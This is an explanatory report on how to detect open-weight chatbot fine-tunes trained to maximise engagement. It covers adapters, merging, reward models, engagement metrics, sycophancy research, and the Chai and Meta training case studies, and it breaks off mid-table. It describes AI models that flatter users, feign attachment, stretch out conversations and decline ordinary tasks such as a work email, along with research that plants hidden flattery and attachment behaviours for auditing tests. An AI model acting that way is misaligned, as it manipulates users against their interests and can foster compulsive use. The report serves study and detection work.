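# Detecting community-released AI models fine-tuned to maximise engagement

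## Open models, fine-tuning and how engagement is measured

An open language model is one whose developer publishes the trained model, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own computer and change it. People usually change such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new material. Hobbyists, volunteer groups and small companies fine-tune open models to write code, play characters or act as companions, and many publish the result as a community release. Some publishers may want above all to keep users talking. Training can teach a model to flatter users, say it is attached to them or prolong a conversation, regardless of the effect on them. Finding such releases requires some knowledge of how people make and share models, and of how companies measure engagement.

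*EmerV-Qwen3-8B* is a small companion release from Infiniaai, a publisher on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Infiniaai took Qwen3-8B, a free chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on chats written for the project, using one consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. EmerV talks readily about feelings and often declines to draft a work email. Anyone may download it, though its page showed only eight downloads in the previous month. Nothing in Infiniaai's description suggests that engagement was the aim, but a model built for engagement could be released with the same kinds of file and an equally warm description.

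### Weights, adapters and merged models

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Training adjusts the weights. When someone else trains a model further, the original is called the base model. EmerV's base model was already a finished chat model.

Adjusting every weight is expensive and produces a file as large as the original. Infiniaai used a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced under the name low-rank adaptation. The weights of a model sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ untouched and learns a correction to it, built from two thin matrices B and A:

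W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, the setting used for EmerV, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W₀. Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from 350 GB to 35 MB. These small files are called adapters. EmerV's adapter takes up about 42 MB and works only when loaded with Qwen3-8B.

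A publisher can also add the correction to the base once and save the result. Infiniaai also offers EmerV in this merged form, as a compressed file of about 5 GB that runs on its own. The base and the correction are no longer separate in that file.

"Merging" also refers to blending several fine-tunes into one model. Many recipes amount to adding up each parent's departure from the common base, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, explain:

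W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

Here W₁ and W₂ are the parents' weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each goes in. Merging works only if the parents are fine-tunes of the same base model, according to *Model Merging* (2026). It needs no training data, so someone can publish a model with a companion fine-tune among its parents while knowing very little about how that parent was trained.

### What a downloader can see

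Hugging Face runs the largest model hub, a site where people upload, describe and download models. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing model ancestry, counted 3,265,679 models there on 23 November 2026. Each model can have a model card, a text file used as its front page. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks publishers to describe the model's intended uses and limitations, training settings, datasets and test results. Publishers can also name the base model and datasets in machine-readable fields. Cards are "not a requirement", according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course*.

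Anyone who downloads a model gets its weights and can run it, which makes behavioural testing possible. The base model is often known too. An adapter doesn't work without its base, so its publisher has a practical reason to name it. Across the whole hub, base models are documented less reliably. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that nobody verifies the base-model field, and they cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

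Training data is available for some releases. RX5950XT's *silicon-based-girlfriend*, a Chinese-language role-play adapter, links to a publicly accessible dataset of 985 samples. Infiniaai describes EmerV's chats in a sentence and links to no dataset. Across Hugging Face models of every kind, the share of downloads going to those with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Models without that disclosure are "open weight" rather than open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Over roughly the same period, the share of downloads going to models from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

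In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic documentation tool over 97,940 Hugging Face models. It found dataset information for 39% of them, training settings for 25%, technical limitations for 17% and intended use for none. The zero probably reflects the tool's limits as well as missing documentation, since many model cards, including EmerV's, describe a purpose in ordinary prose. The sample also excluded models with 100 downloads or fewer, a group that includes many small companion releases.

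Even an accurate model card can omit the information that matters most for detecting engagement training. Suppose a publisher generates 10,000 companion replies, keeps the 3,000 that drew the longest responses from test users, and trains a model on those. A card that reads "fine-tuned on 3,000 companion chats" would be accurate but would leave out the selection criterion. The hub's metadata guidance covers datasets, licences and test results, but it includes no field for the reward used in training or the rule used to choose examples. Publishers can describe these in prose, but the form does not require it.

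### Four ways to shape a chatbot's replies

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the stages developers usually follow to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. Four techniques matter here, and community publishers can use any of them.

Supervised fine-tuning is training on example replies. The publisher collects prompts x, each with a reply y, and the software adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more probable. It maximises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍₍ₜ₎₎) over all tokens in all the replies, where yₜ is one token and y₍₍ₜ₎₎ stands for the tokens before it. The model tends to pick up whatever the examples have in common, such as a tone or a habit of closing with a question. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted behaviours such as flattery in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by training an adapter on 6,000 transcripts,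 half showing the behaviour and half ordinary chats. The proportions can matter a good deal. The first version of opus-research's *Ember*, a companion adapter, sounded like a bland support bot when hand-written conversations in the companion's voice made up about 2% of the training mix. At 38%, the personality came through, though the maker had also moved to a larger base model, which may explain part of the change. The successful run used about 4,000 conversations, took 20 minutes and cost about $2.

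In preference training, someone marks one reply to a prompt as better than another, and training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. Some variants, such as the Kahneman-Tversky Optimization that Sheshadri and colleagues used for some of their models, use separate collections of good and bad replies instead of pairs. The procedure is the same whether "better" means more accurate, more polite or more likely to draw another message from the user. A preference dataset can therefore train a model to increase engagement even if the word "engagement" appears nowhere in it.

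Reinforcement learning usually uses a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score, r(x, y). Developers mostly train reward models on pairwise comparisons, as Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers reply a to reply b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), so a larger gap in score makes a preference for the higher-scoring reply more likely. The chatbot then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Developers can also train reward models on users' behaviour instead of paid annotators' judgements. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with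 Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for the Chai companion app on signals such as whether a user kept writing. After training, the chatbot runs without the reward model, so the developer has no technical need to publish the reward model.

Best-of-N selection does not change the chatbot's weights. The system drafts N replies, y₁ to y_N, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the draft with the highest r(x, yᵢ). Generating more drafts takes more computing and gives the reward model's mistakes more chances to affect the choice. Sriraman and Block warn that, with a large N, the winner may be a poor reply that scores well. Irvine and colleagues used four drafts by default. Engagement-seeking can be harder to detect in such a system because the selector is a separate program. A person who downloads only the chatbot gets the unselected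 drafts, which may look innocuous. Selection can still affect the weights if the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the winning replies, a technique that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls rejection sampling.

### Measuring engagement

Three measures recur in work on companion chatbots, and Irvine and colleagues define all of them.

Mean conversation length = user messages in all conversations ÷ number of conversations

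Regeneration rate = replies that users asked the chatbot to redo at least once ÷ all replies

Day-30 retention = users who chat on the 30th day after their first conversation ÷ all users who started

An operator, whoever runs the model as a service, wants a low regeneration rate and high values on the other measures. Retention is closest to what a business cares about, but it takes the longest to measure because everyone in the test group has to stay on the same chatbot for a month.

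Engagement measures can give conflicting results. The table shows how each of five imaginary users would respond to two versions of a chatbot. It gives the number of messages they would send in their first conversation and whether they would chat on day 30.

| User | Version A: messages | Version A: day 30 | Version B: messages | Version B: day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | yes | 4 | no |
| 2 | 10 | yes | 5 | no |
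| 3 | 12 | no | 6 | no |
| 4 | 9 | yes | 40 | yes |
| 5 | 11 | no | 45 | no |

Under version A, the five users send 50 messages, so mean conversation length is 50 ÷ 5 = 10, and retention is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. Under version B, they send 100 messages, so mean length doubles to 20, but retention drops to 1 ÷ 5 = 20%. If users regenerate 5 of the 50 replies under A and 8 of the 100 under B, the regeneration rate also improves, from 10% to 8%. An operator who looked only at conversation length and regeneration rate would choose B, even though three of the five users sent fewer messages and two of the three who would have come back under A did not.

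Training can raise one measure of engagement much more than another. In Chai's trials, a reward model trained to predict continued conversation raised mean conversation length by 23.6% and retention by 12.1%, while one trained on regeneration requests raised length by only 3.6% but retention by 24.7%. A model selected for "engagement" may therefore behave quite differently depending on which measure its developer chose. None of these measures distinguishes users who enjoy the chats from users who would like to stop.

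All three also depend on usage logs. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, the publisher usually learns nothing about the conversations. A community publisher who wants to train on engagement therefore needs data from another source, such as their own app, a group of testers or a public dataset. Irvine and colleagues released their dataset of 50 million partial conversations labelled with what the user did next.

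### Where engagement-seeking can sit in a chatbot

Usage figures describe a whole product, and the model's weights are only one part of it. Fine-tuning can build engagement-seeking behaviour into the weights, so that every copy of the file includes it. Infiniaai claims that EmerV's personality in general is built in this way, saying that the voice "lives in the weights" and needs no further instructions.

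The system prompt is another layer. It is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. Character descriptions on role-play apps work in much the same way, so one model can play thousands of characters. Chai's retention trials kept each user on one chatbot but let them switch characters freely. An instruction such as "be hurt when the user wants to leave" could make an otherwise unremarkable model clingy. opus-research, Ember's maker, ships it with a system prompt and roughly estimates that 70% of the companion's voice comes from the prompt and 30% from training. If that is anywhere near right, an auditor who loads the adapter without its prompt will be testing a noticeably different companion.

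Reply selection happens after the model has written its drafts. It includes best-of-N and filters that block certain replies; opus-research recommends running Ember behind such a filter to catch replies that cross its boundaries. An operator could add an engagement scorer at the same stage.

The app around the model can also affect engagement through features such as notifications, daily streaks or messages that a character appears to send while the user is away. Reply speed matters too, as mean conversation length fell by about 3% when Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by an extra second without changing the model.

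The publisher of a community release controls the weights and can suggest a prompt, while the operator chooses the prompt actually used, the selector and the app. Sometimes one company does both, but often the publisher does not know who is running the model. The same file may run in a plain text window on one person's laptop and in an app that sends its users a reminder every night.

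## What counts as a deliberately engagement-maximising fine-tune

Calling a community release deliberately engagement-maximising means claiming that its publisher trained it to keep people talking, or chose its behaviour for that reason. An auditor who downloads the model can observe only how it behaves, and users can report only how using it affected them. Purpose, behaviour and effect often go together, but not always, and several common words for chatbot behaviour don't distinguish between them.

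### Flattery, warmth, attachment and overuse

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Researchers agree on the central cases but disagree about the rest. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, asked 106 experts to rate 24 chatbot behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The experts gave their highest average rating to dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

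Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a stricter rule with three conditions, which a kind tone alone does not meet. The user must have signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the reply must move towards it, and the move must reduce accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction.

Warmth is a friendly, empathetic style, and a warm reply can still disagree. Some sycophancy tests, however, partly penalise tact. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite online comments more considerately. The comments told people they were in the wrong, and the rewrites kept that verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy.

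Relationship-seeking behaviour goes further than warmth. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a combination of human-like cues, such as simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and behaviour that builds a bond, such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

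A model counts as engagement-maximising if someone trained it, or selected among versions or replies, to increase measured use. Because this depends on how the model was made, a single reply cannot show it.

A user is compulsively engaged when they keep using a chatbot against their own wishes or interests, which is different from using it heavily. Kirk and colleagues draw on psychology's distinction between liking an experience and wanting to continue it, since people sometimes keep wanting what they enjoy less and less. Researchers usually look for compulsion with questionnaires. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), participants rated statements about opening a chatbot without meaning to, losing sleep over it and hiding the extent of their use from family. Chatbot addiction has no consensus definition, according to *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*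 (2026), and some critics see too little evidence of real impairment to justify the term.

The table illustrates the differences between the five with invented replies to the same message. In it, the user says they have three months' rent saved, will quit their job tomorrow to write a novel, and expect the money to last until the book sells.

| Present | Reply | Why the others are absent |
|---|---|---|
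| Sycophancy | "Yes. Three months is enough. Resign tomorrow." | The tone is cold, and nothing invites a bond or another message. |
| Warmth | "You've wanted this for years, and it shows. Three months is too short, though. Keep the job until you have a draft." | The reply corrects the user and claims no feelings. |
| Relationship-seeking | "That plan won't work. I quit a job the same way once, and I've never told anyone else." | The reply disagrees bluntly, but it invents a past and shares a secret. |
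| Engagement-maximisation | "Three months is too short. One other cost catches most new novelists. Want to guess it?" | There is no flattery or bond. The label applies only if someone trained or selected the model for longer chats. |
| Compulsive engagement | "Three months' rent pays for three months." | The reply is plain. The user has asked the same question 40 times tonight and wants to stop. |

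### Three ways to define the target

Under a definition based on training objective, a fine-tune counts if its maker used engagement as the training target, used it to select data, replies or versions, or chose a behaviour because it raises engagement. To apply this definition, an investigator needs the training code, the reward model, the selection rule for examples or the maker's own account, and publishers of community releases rarely have to provide any of these. The definition includes harmless models and failed ones, such as a model trained to lengthen conversations that ends up no more engaging than before. It misses models that inherit the behaviour, as when a hobbyist merges a companion model into their own release without knowing it was trained for engagement.

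A definition by behaviour covers any model that flatters users, bonds with them or prolongs conversations beyond some threshold. It is much easier to apply, because an auditor needs only the model and a set of prompts. But it includes models that are merely warm or badly trained, and misses those that hold attention by other means, such as good plots. The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model abandons its answers under pushback, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures face-saving in personal advice.

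A definition by effect covers a model if using it leads to compulsion or other harm. Some American bills take roughly this approach, including one in California that defines excessive sycophancy by its likely damage to users' autonomy. Applying the definition requires evidence from users, preferably ones randomly assigned to different models. Kirk and colleagues ran such a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. An adapter that few people have downloaded is unlikely to be tested this way. The definition would also include an ordinary model that vulnerable people overuse, but not a manipulative one that has no users yet. Questionnaires may also miss people who feel they have a problem. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who considered themselves dependent on chatbots disagreed, on average, with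 the items on a dependence scale.

The label is best defined by training objective, because only that definition makes sense of the word "deliberately". Behaviour is then evidence of the objective, and harm is a separate question. The definition also requires that the publisher knew what they were selecting for, so it excludes a model that a hobbyist made engagement-maximising by accident when merging other models.

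### Five hard cases

A hobbyist might train a role-play model on well-written fiction, and people might love it and spend whole evenings with it. A test for relationship-seeking would probably flag the model, because a character in a romance talks about its past and says it has missed you. But the maker wanted good fiction, and long evenings alone don't show compulsion. Some users of similar products do describe compulsion. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) reports that the most frequent theme in teenagers' posts about relying too much on the role-play service Character.AI was wanting to continue while feeling bad about it. Those teenagers were already worried enough to post, so the finding is weak evidence about users in general. If the hobbyist had instead trained ten versions and released the one with the longest test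 chats, that model would be engagement-maximising, even if its weights were identical to those of the first.

A language tutor model that a company fine-tunes with a reward for return visits clearly meets the definition too, even if it corrects every mistake, flatters nobody and teaches people Spanish. The label doesn't imply harm, so including the tutor shouldn't seem unfair. The reward is still a good reason to test it, since easy lessons and generous praise also bring people back.

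A warm model made for lonely users presents the opposite problem. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations, had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the result, without using any measure of engagement. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. A publisher who wants only to comfort people can therefore release a more sycophantic model by accident. The model may not comfort them either. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking models increased attachment, but a month of chatting did not discernibly improve psychosocial health. Such a model may deserve a warning on its page, but its maker did not set out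 to maximise engagement.

Researchers sometimes build flattering models to test detection methods. Sheshadri and colleagues made one that always flatters the user "in a sensible and appropriate way" and another that steers conversations towards emotional attachment. Neither counts under a definition based on objective, though both should under one based on behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 models from Sheshadri and colleagues' collection, all built on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and its lead over plain Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points even at the low end of the margin of error. The attachment model passed, but the flattering model failed, as did one trained to defer to users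 when they are wrong. Kane and colleagues set a high threshold because they wanted clear-cut test cases, but a behavioural definition with a similar threshold would miss a model trained specifically to flatter.

A further complication is that anyone can reuse research models. If a companion app's operator picked the attachment model because it kept customers talking, the operator would have selected for engagement even though the researchers had not.

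Perhaps the hardest case is a fine-tune that copies a retired chatbot's personality. A fan might train an open model on old transcripts simply to recreate the chatbot. If the original company had trained its chatbot on users' approval, the copy could reproduce the results of that training without the fan intending it. Another publisher might make the same copy from the same transcripts because the old chatbot was known for keeping people hooked. That release would count as deliberately engagement-maximising, even though the two files could be identical. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by treating sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, on the grounds that intent is "not directly observable" in most studies.

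### Inherited sycophancy

The word "sycophancy" suggests a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, note that it traditionally means calculated insincerity for personal gain. They recommend more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for tests that don't measure how people perceive the replies. Ordinary chat models are already sycophantic, and fine-tunes inherit this from the models they start from. A publisher who never thought about flattery could therefore release a model that scores high for sycophancy, so a high score alone doesn't show intent.

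There is good evidence that ordinary models are sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts.

Whether a fine-tune inherited its sycophancy depends on which stage of training introduced it. Preference training is the usual suspected cause, because whoever picks the better reply may favour the more flattering one. Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that it is the primary cause. If they are right, a publisher who did only supervised fine-tuning on an untuned base model and still got a sycophantic result would need to explain why.

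Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the usual explanation on three small models whose developers released a saved version after each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion weights), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They ran SycEval and ELEPHANT on each version, along with the Perez tests, which measure agreement with opinions the user has stated. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

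| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
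| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the model already had at least 92% of its final preference-trained score after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. The 92% figure slightly overstates the share on the Perez tests, where a model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50 rather than zero. Measured from 50, Tülu 3 had about 83% of its later score. OLMo 3's Perez score rose by nearly 12 points after preference training, in a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

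Yang and colleagues also found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with the user from disagreeing, and measured how strongly training examples activated it. On average, supervised and preference examples activated it to a broadly similar degree, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised ones. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were supervised. Datasets about personas also tended to rank high, which is relevant to companion models because their makers often train on persona data. Preference training also encouraged agreement to some extent, since preferred replies activated the pattern more than rejected ones in all three model families.

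The study is limited by its small models, English-only tests and use of other language models as graders. Larger models that had already been through preference training also wrote much of the supervised training data, so people's taste for flattery may have entered through that data. Yang and colleagues did not test community fine-tunes, but it is reasonable to expect such models to inherit sycophancy, because there is no particular reason to think that lightly training a sycophantic chat model on something unrelated would remove it.

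Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories. In most of these histories, the tendency to yield to users was present before the stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot. But which questions a model yielded on depended on its own later training. Two models from the same base could yield to a similar degree on average, but on quite different questions. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a publisher did, and the pattern across questions may be a better one.

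*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that base models readily defer to a claim in the prompt but seldom drop an earlier answer when the user objects. Every later version does drop its answer. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement, because Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves. On either account, a finished chat model is already sycophantic before a community publisher downloads it.

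### Evidence of purpose

An auditor who wants to establish purpose can start by running the same tests on the base model. If the fine-tune scores much higher, it did not inherit the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, had caused the warm models' errors. Such comparisons show what the training changed but not why the publisher wanted the change, and in that study the sycophancy was a side effect.

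The choice of training data can be stronger evidence of intent. A collection of gentle, sympathetic replies has many innocent uses, but it is harder to think of one for thousands of examples in which a character sulks whenever the user tries to say goodbye. Even then, the publisher may have downloaded the examples without reading them.

A stated target is stronger evidence, and developers sometimes publish one. Meta's engineers trained character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger from the open model Llama 3.1, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states their aim: "We define our goal as improving user engagement breadth and depth". Classifying those models requires no behavioural test. Informal statements deserve less weight, because a hobbyist who advertises a companion as "addictive" may be boasting about a model trained on ordinary role-play.

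A known training reward can be enough to classify a fine-tune as deliberately engagement-maximising, even when the publisher states no goal. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used its scores to help choose replies for further training. Irvine and colleagues used reward models in a similar way for the Chai app. An investigator who found such a scorer in a community publisher's training code would have direct evidence of engagement-maximisation, even if the resulting chatbot seemed restrained.

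Users often infer purpose from much less evidence. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Many of the users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic to keep people engaged and subscribed. One compared this to the design of social networks. Others blamed training on human ratings, the flattery in human writing or users themselves.

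Some of these users tested the chatbot quite carefully, by proposing bad business ideas or putting the same question to rival models. Their tests were good evidence of sycophancy, but not of the reason for it. One user had something closer to evidence of purpose: instructions, said to come from an earlier ChatGPT system prompt, telling the model to match the user's tone and "vibe". If the instructions are genuine, they show that OpenAI chose an accommodating style, but not that it did so to increase use.

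The business explanation is at least plausible for a company that sells subscriptions and can see how long people chat, but less so for someone who gives away an adapter and never learns how long anyone talked to it.

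## How engagement-seeking behaviour is trained in

To train a chatbot to hold people's attention, a developer needs a way to tell which replies do so. A company with a busy app can learn this from its usage logs. Most community publishers have no such logs, but they can use another company's data, have a second model simulate users, or write examples in a style they expect people to like. Companies and researchers have tried all of these methods, only some of which change the model file that a publisher uploads.

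### Choosing among draft replies at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters, many made by other users. In their 2023 experiments on the app, Irvine and colleagues used a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, that had been fine-tuned on novels. They had found that ordinary conversation data made a chatbot bland.

The team took its labels from the app's logs because paying people to judge how engaging each reply was would have been slow. One rule counted a reply as good if the user then sent at least a set number of more messages, and a threshold of two worked best. Another counted a reply as good unless the user asked the chatbot to redo it. A stricter rule required both conditions.

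Suppose a user has six exchanges with a character and regenerates the third reply. The continuation rule marks the first four replies as good, because at least two user messages followed each of them, and the last two as bad. The regeneration rule marks only the third as bad. The combined rule marks only the first, second and fourth as good. None of the rules depends on what the replies said. The continuation rule marks the last two replies as bad even if the user left because it was bedtime or because the fifth reply had solved their problem, and it would mark as good a hurtful reply that provoked two angry messages.

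The team trained reward models on these labels and used the models to choose among four drafts of each reply. The smallest reward model had 124 million weights, about 2% as many as the chatbot.

To measure the effect, Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests, which assign users to different versions of a product and compare what they do. In the main test, three groups of new users each used the chatbot with a different reward model for 30 days, while a fourth group used it without one. The table gives the changes relative to the fourth group.

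| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regeneration rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Combining the labels gave the highest retention, but the margins of error (about 4.5 points either way) overlap with those for the regeneration label alone, so the combination may have added little. The regeneration label's larger effect on retention may mean that people return to a chatbot that rarely irritates them, even if their conversations are no longer than before. The paper is clearly a draft, with "X%" in place of some results, and its findings come from a company with an interest in them. Still, the tests used real users and the main effects are large.

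Star ratings were a much weaker training signal. About 84% of the ratings on the app were the maximum of four, and a reward model trained to predict four-star replies raised conversation length by 1.2%, well within the margin of error. Each tenfold increase in the number of replies labelled from usage data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold larger reward model added about 5.

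All of these gains, including the 30% rise in retention, came from selecting replies, which left the chatbot's weights unchanged. The reward model that selected the replies also worked on a chatbot it had not been built for. Without it, Pygmalion, a different fine-tune of GPT-J available on Hugging Face, held conversations about 16% longer than those of Chai's unassisted chatbot. With the reward model choosing Pygmalion's replies, they were 54% longer.

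Chai later began training its models' weights for engagement. According to Chai Research's timeline, in May 2023 the company deployed a model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends". In March 2024 it added direct preference optimisation and reported 20% more engagement. A year later it reported a further 15% from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The timeline gives no details of how Chai measured these gains, so they are weaker evidence than the 2023 trials.

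GRPO shows how a small difference in predicted engagement can shape a model. The chatbot writes several replies to the same prompt, and each reply i gets a score rᵢ. The software then calculates how far the score lies from the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Four replies with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 get values of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the last reply more probable and the first less so. Because the values are relative, training favours the reply that seems most likely to keep the user talking, even when all four are decent, and this effect accumulates over thousands of prompts.

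### Chaiverse and the contest for outside developers

In April 2023, Chai opened a platform called Chaiverse to outside developers, who could fine-tune a model on any data they liked and have Chai host it and serve it to the app's users. *Chaiverse* (2024), a white paper from Chai Research, reports that developers had submitted 1,211 models by January 2024 and that the company's main metric is user engagement, calculated from screen time in the app.

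The scheme offered money as well as an audience. Chai Research's press release *Chai Prize* (2023) announced a $1 million competition "evaluated by real user engagement". Chai Research's *Chaiverse*, the download page for the contest software, explains that prizes followed a leaderboard based on ratings from app users who had entered an "arena mode", so the money did not depend directly on screen time. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer*, Chai's founder William Beauchamp said that users picked the better of two replies from different models, and that about 5,000 replies were enough to rank a new model accurately.

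The contest therefore rewarded developers for winning side-by-side choices. Chai used screen time and retention to decide what to do with the winners. It preferred "blending", in which the app picks one of several models at random to write each reply, so a user gets some replies from a clever model and some from a funny one. The white paper reports that a combination of the top community models raised day-30 engagement by 40% over Chai's own models, and by 68% over OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It does not give the number of users or the margin of error.

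Side-by-side choices don't measure whether a user will stay for a month, and Beauchamp acknowledged that ratings can mislead, telling Latent Space that he could make any model 20% funnier just by training it to swear. But the contest still let developers select for something close to engagement without usage logs. They got a score for each submission and tried again. Beauchamp said that their first models almost always did badly, and that after several attempts with no improvement the score would suddenly jump. A developer who kept only the versions that climbed the leaderboard, knowing what the leaderboard was for, would arguably meet this report's definition of deliberate engagement-maximisation.

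Chaiverse required submissions to be on Hugging Face, so models tuned to win its contest may be among community releases. Their weights could look like those of any other role-play fine-tune, and the record of the competing versions would be stored elsewhere.

The prize seems to have faded. By the time of the interview, about a year after the white paper, Chai had paid out a little over $100,000, and Beauchamp said the money had not changed how often people submitted models. The money did pay for computing, and one 17-year-old spent a $1,000 award on a machine for training more models. On its home page in early 2026, Chai said it had "tried paying developers" but that feedback and recognition motivated them more, and it described the hundreds of models then in service as trained in-house. It is unclear whether outsiders can still submit models. The app was still running in April 2026, when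 PiunikaWeb (2026) reported a backlash over the loss of users' old chats.

### Training on hearts and thumbs

Users also tell a company directly what they like by tapping a heart or a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a version of its Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply.

Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. The team collected 1 million examples, ensured that a tenth had one, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. They chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. Among new users, a Love rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after controlling for some other differences between users. The link may not be causal, since people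 who already enjoy a chatbot may both tap more hearts and come back more often.

The reward model's scores predicted Love reactions well. Han and colleagues used the model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to attract Love reactions, on their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at r = 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions when Meta tested those versions on real users, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Ten closely related models is a small sample, but the result suggests that a developer with such a reward model could predict an audience's reaction before release.

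The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on Love varied. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
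|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
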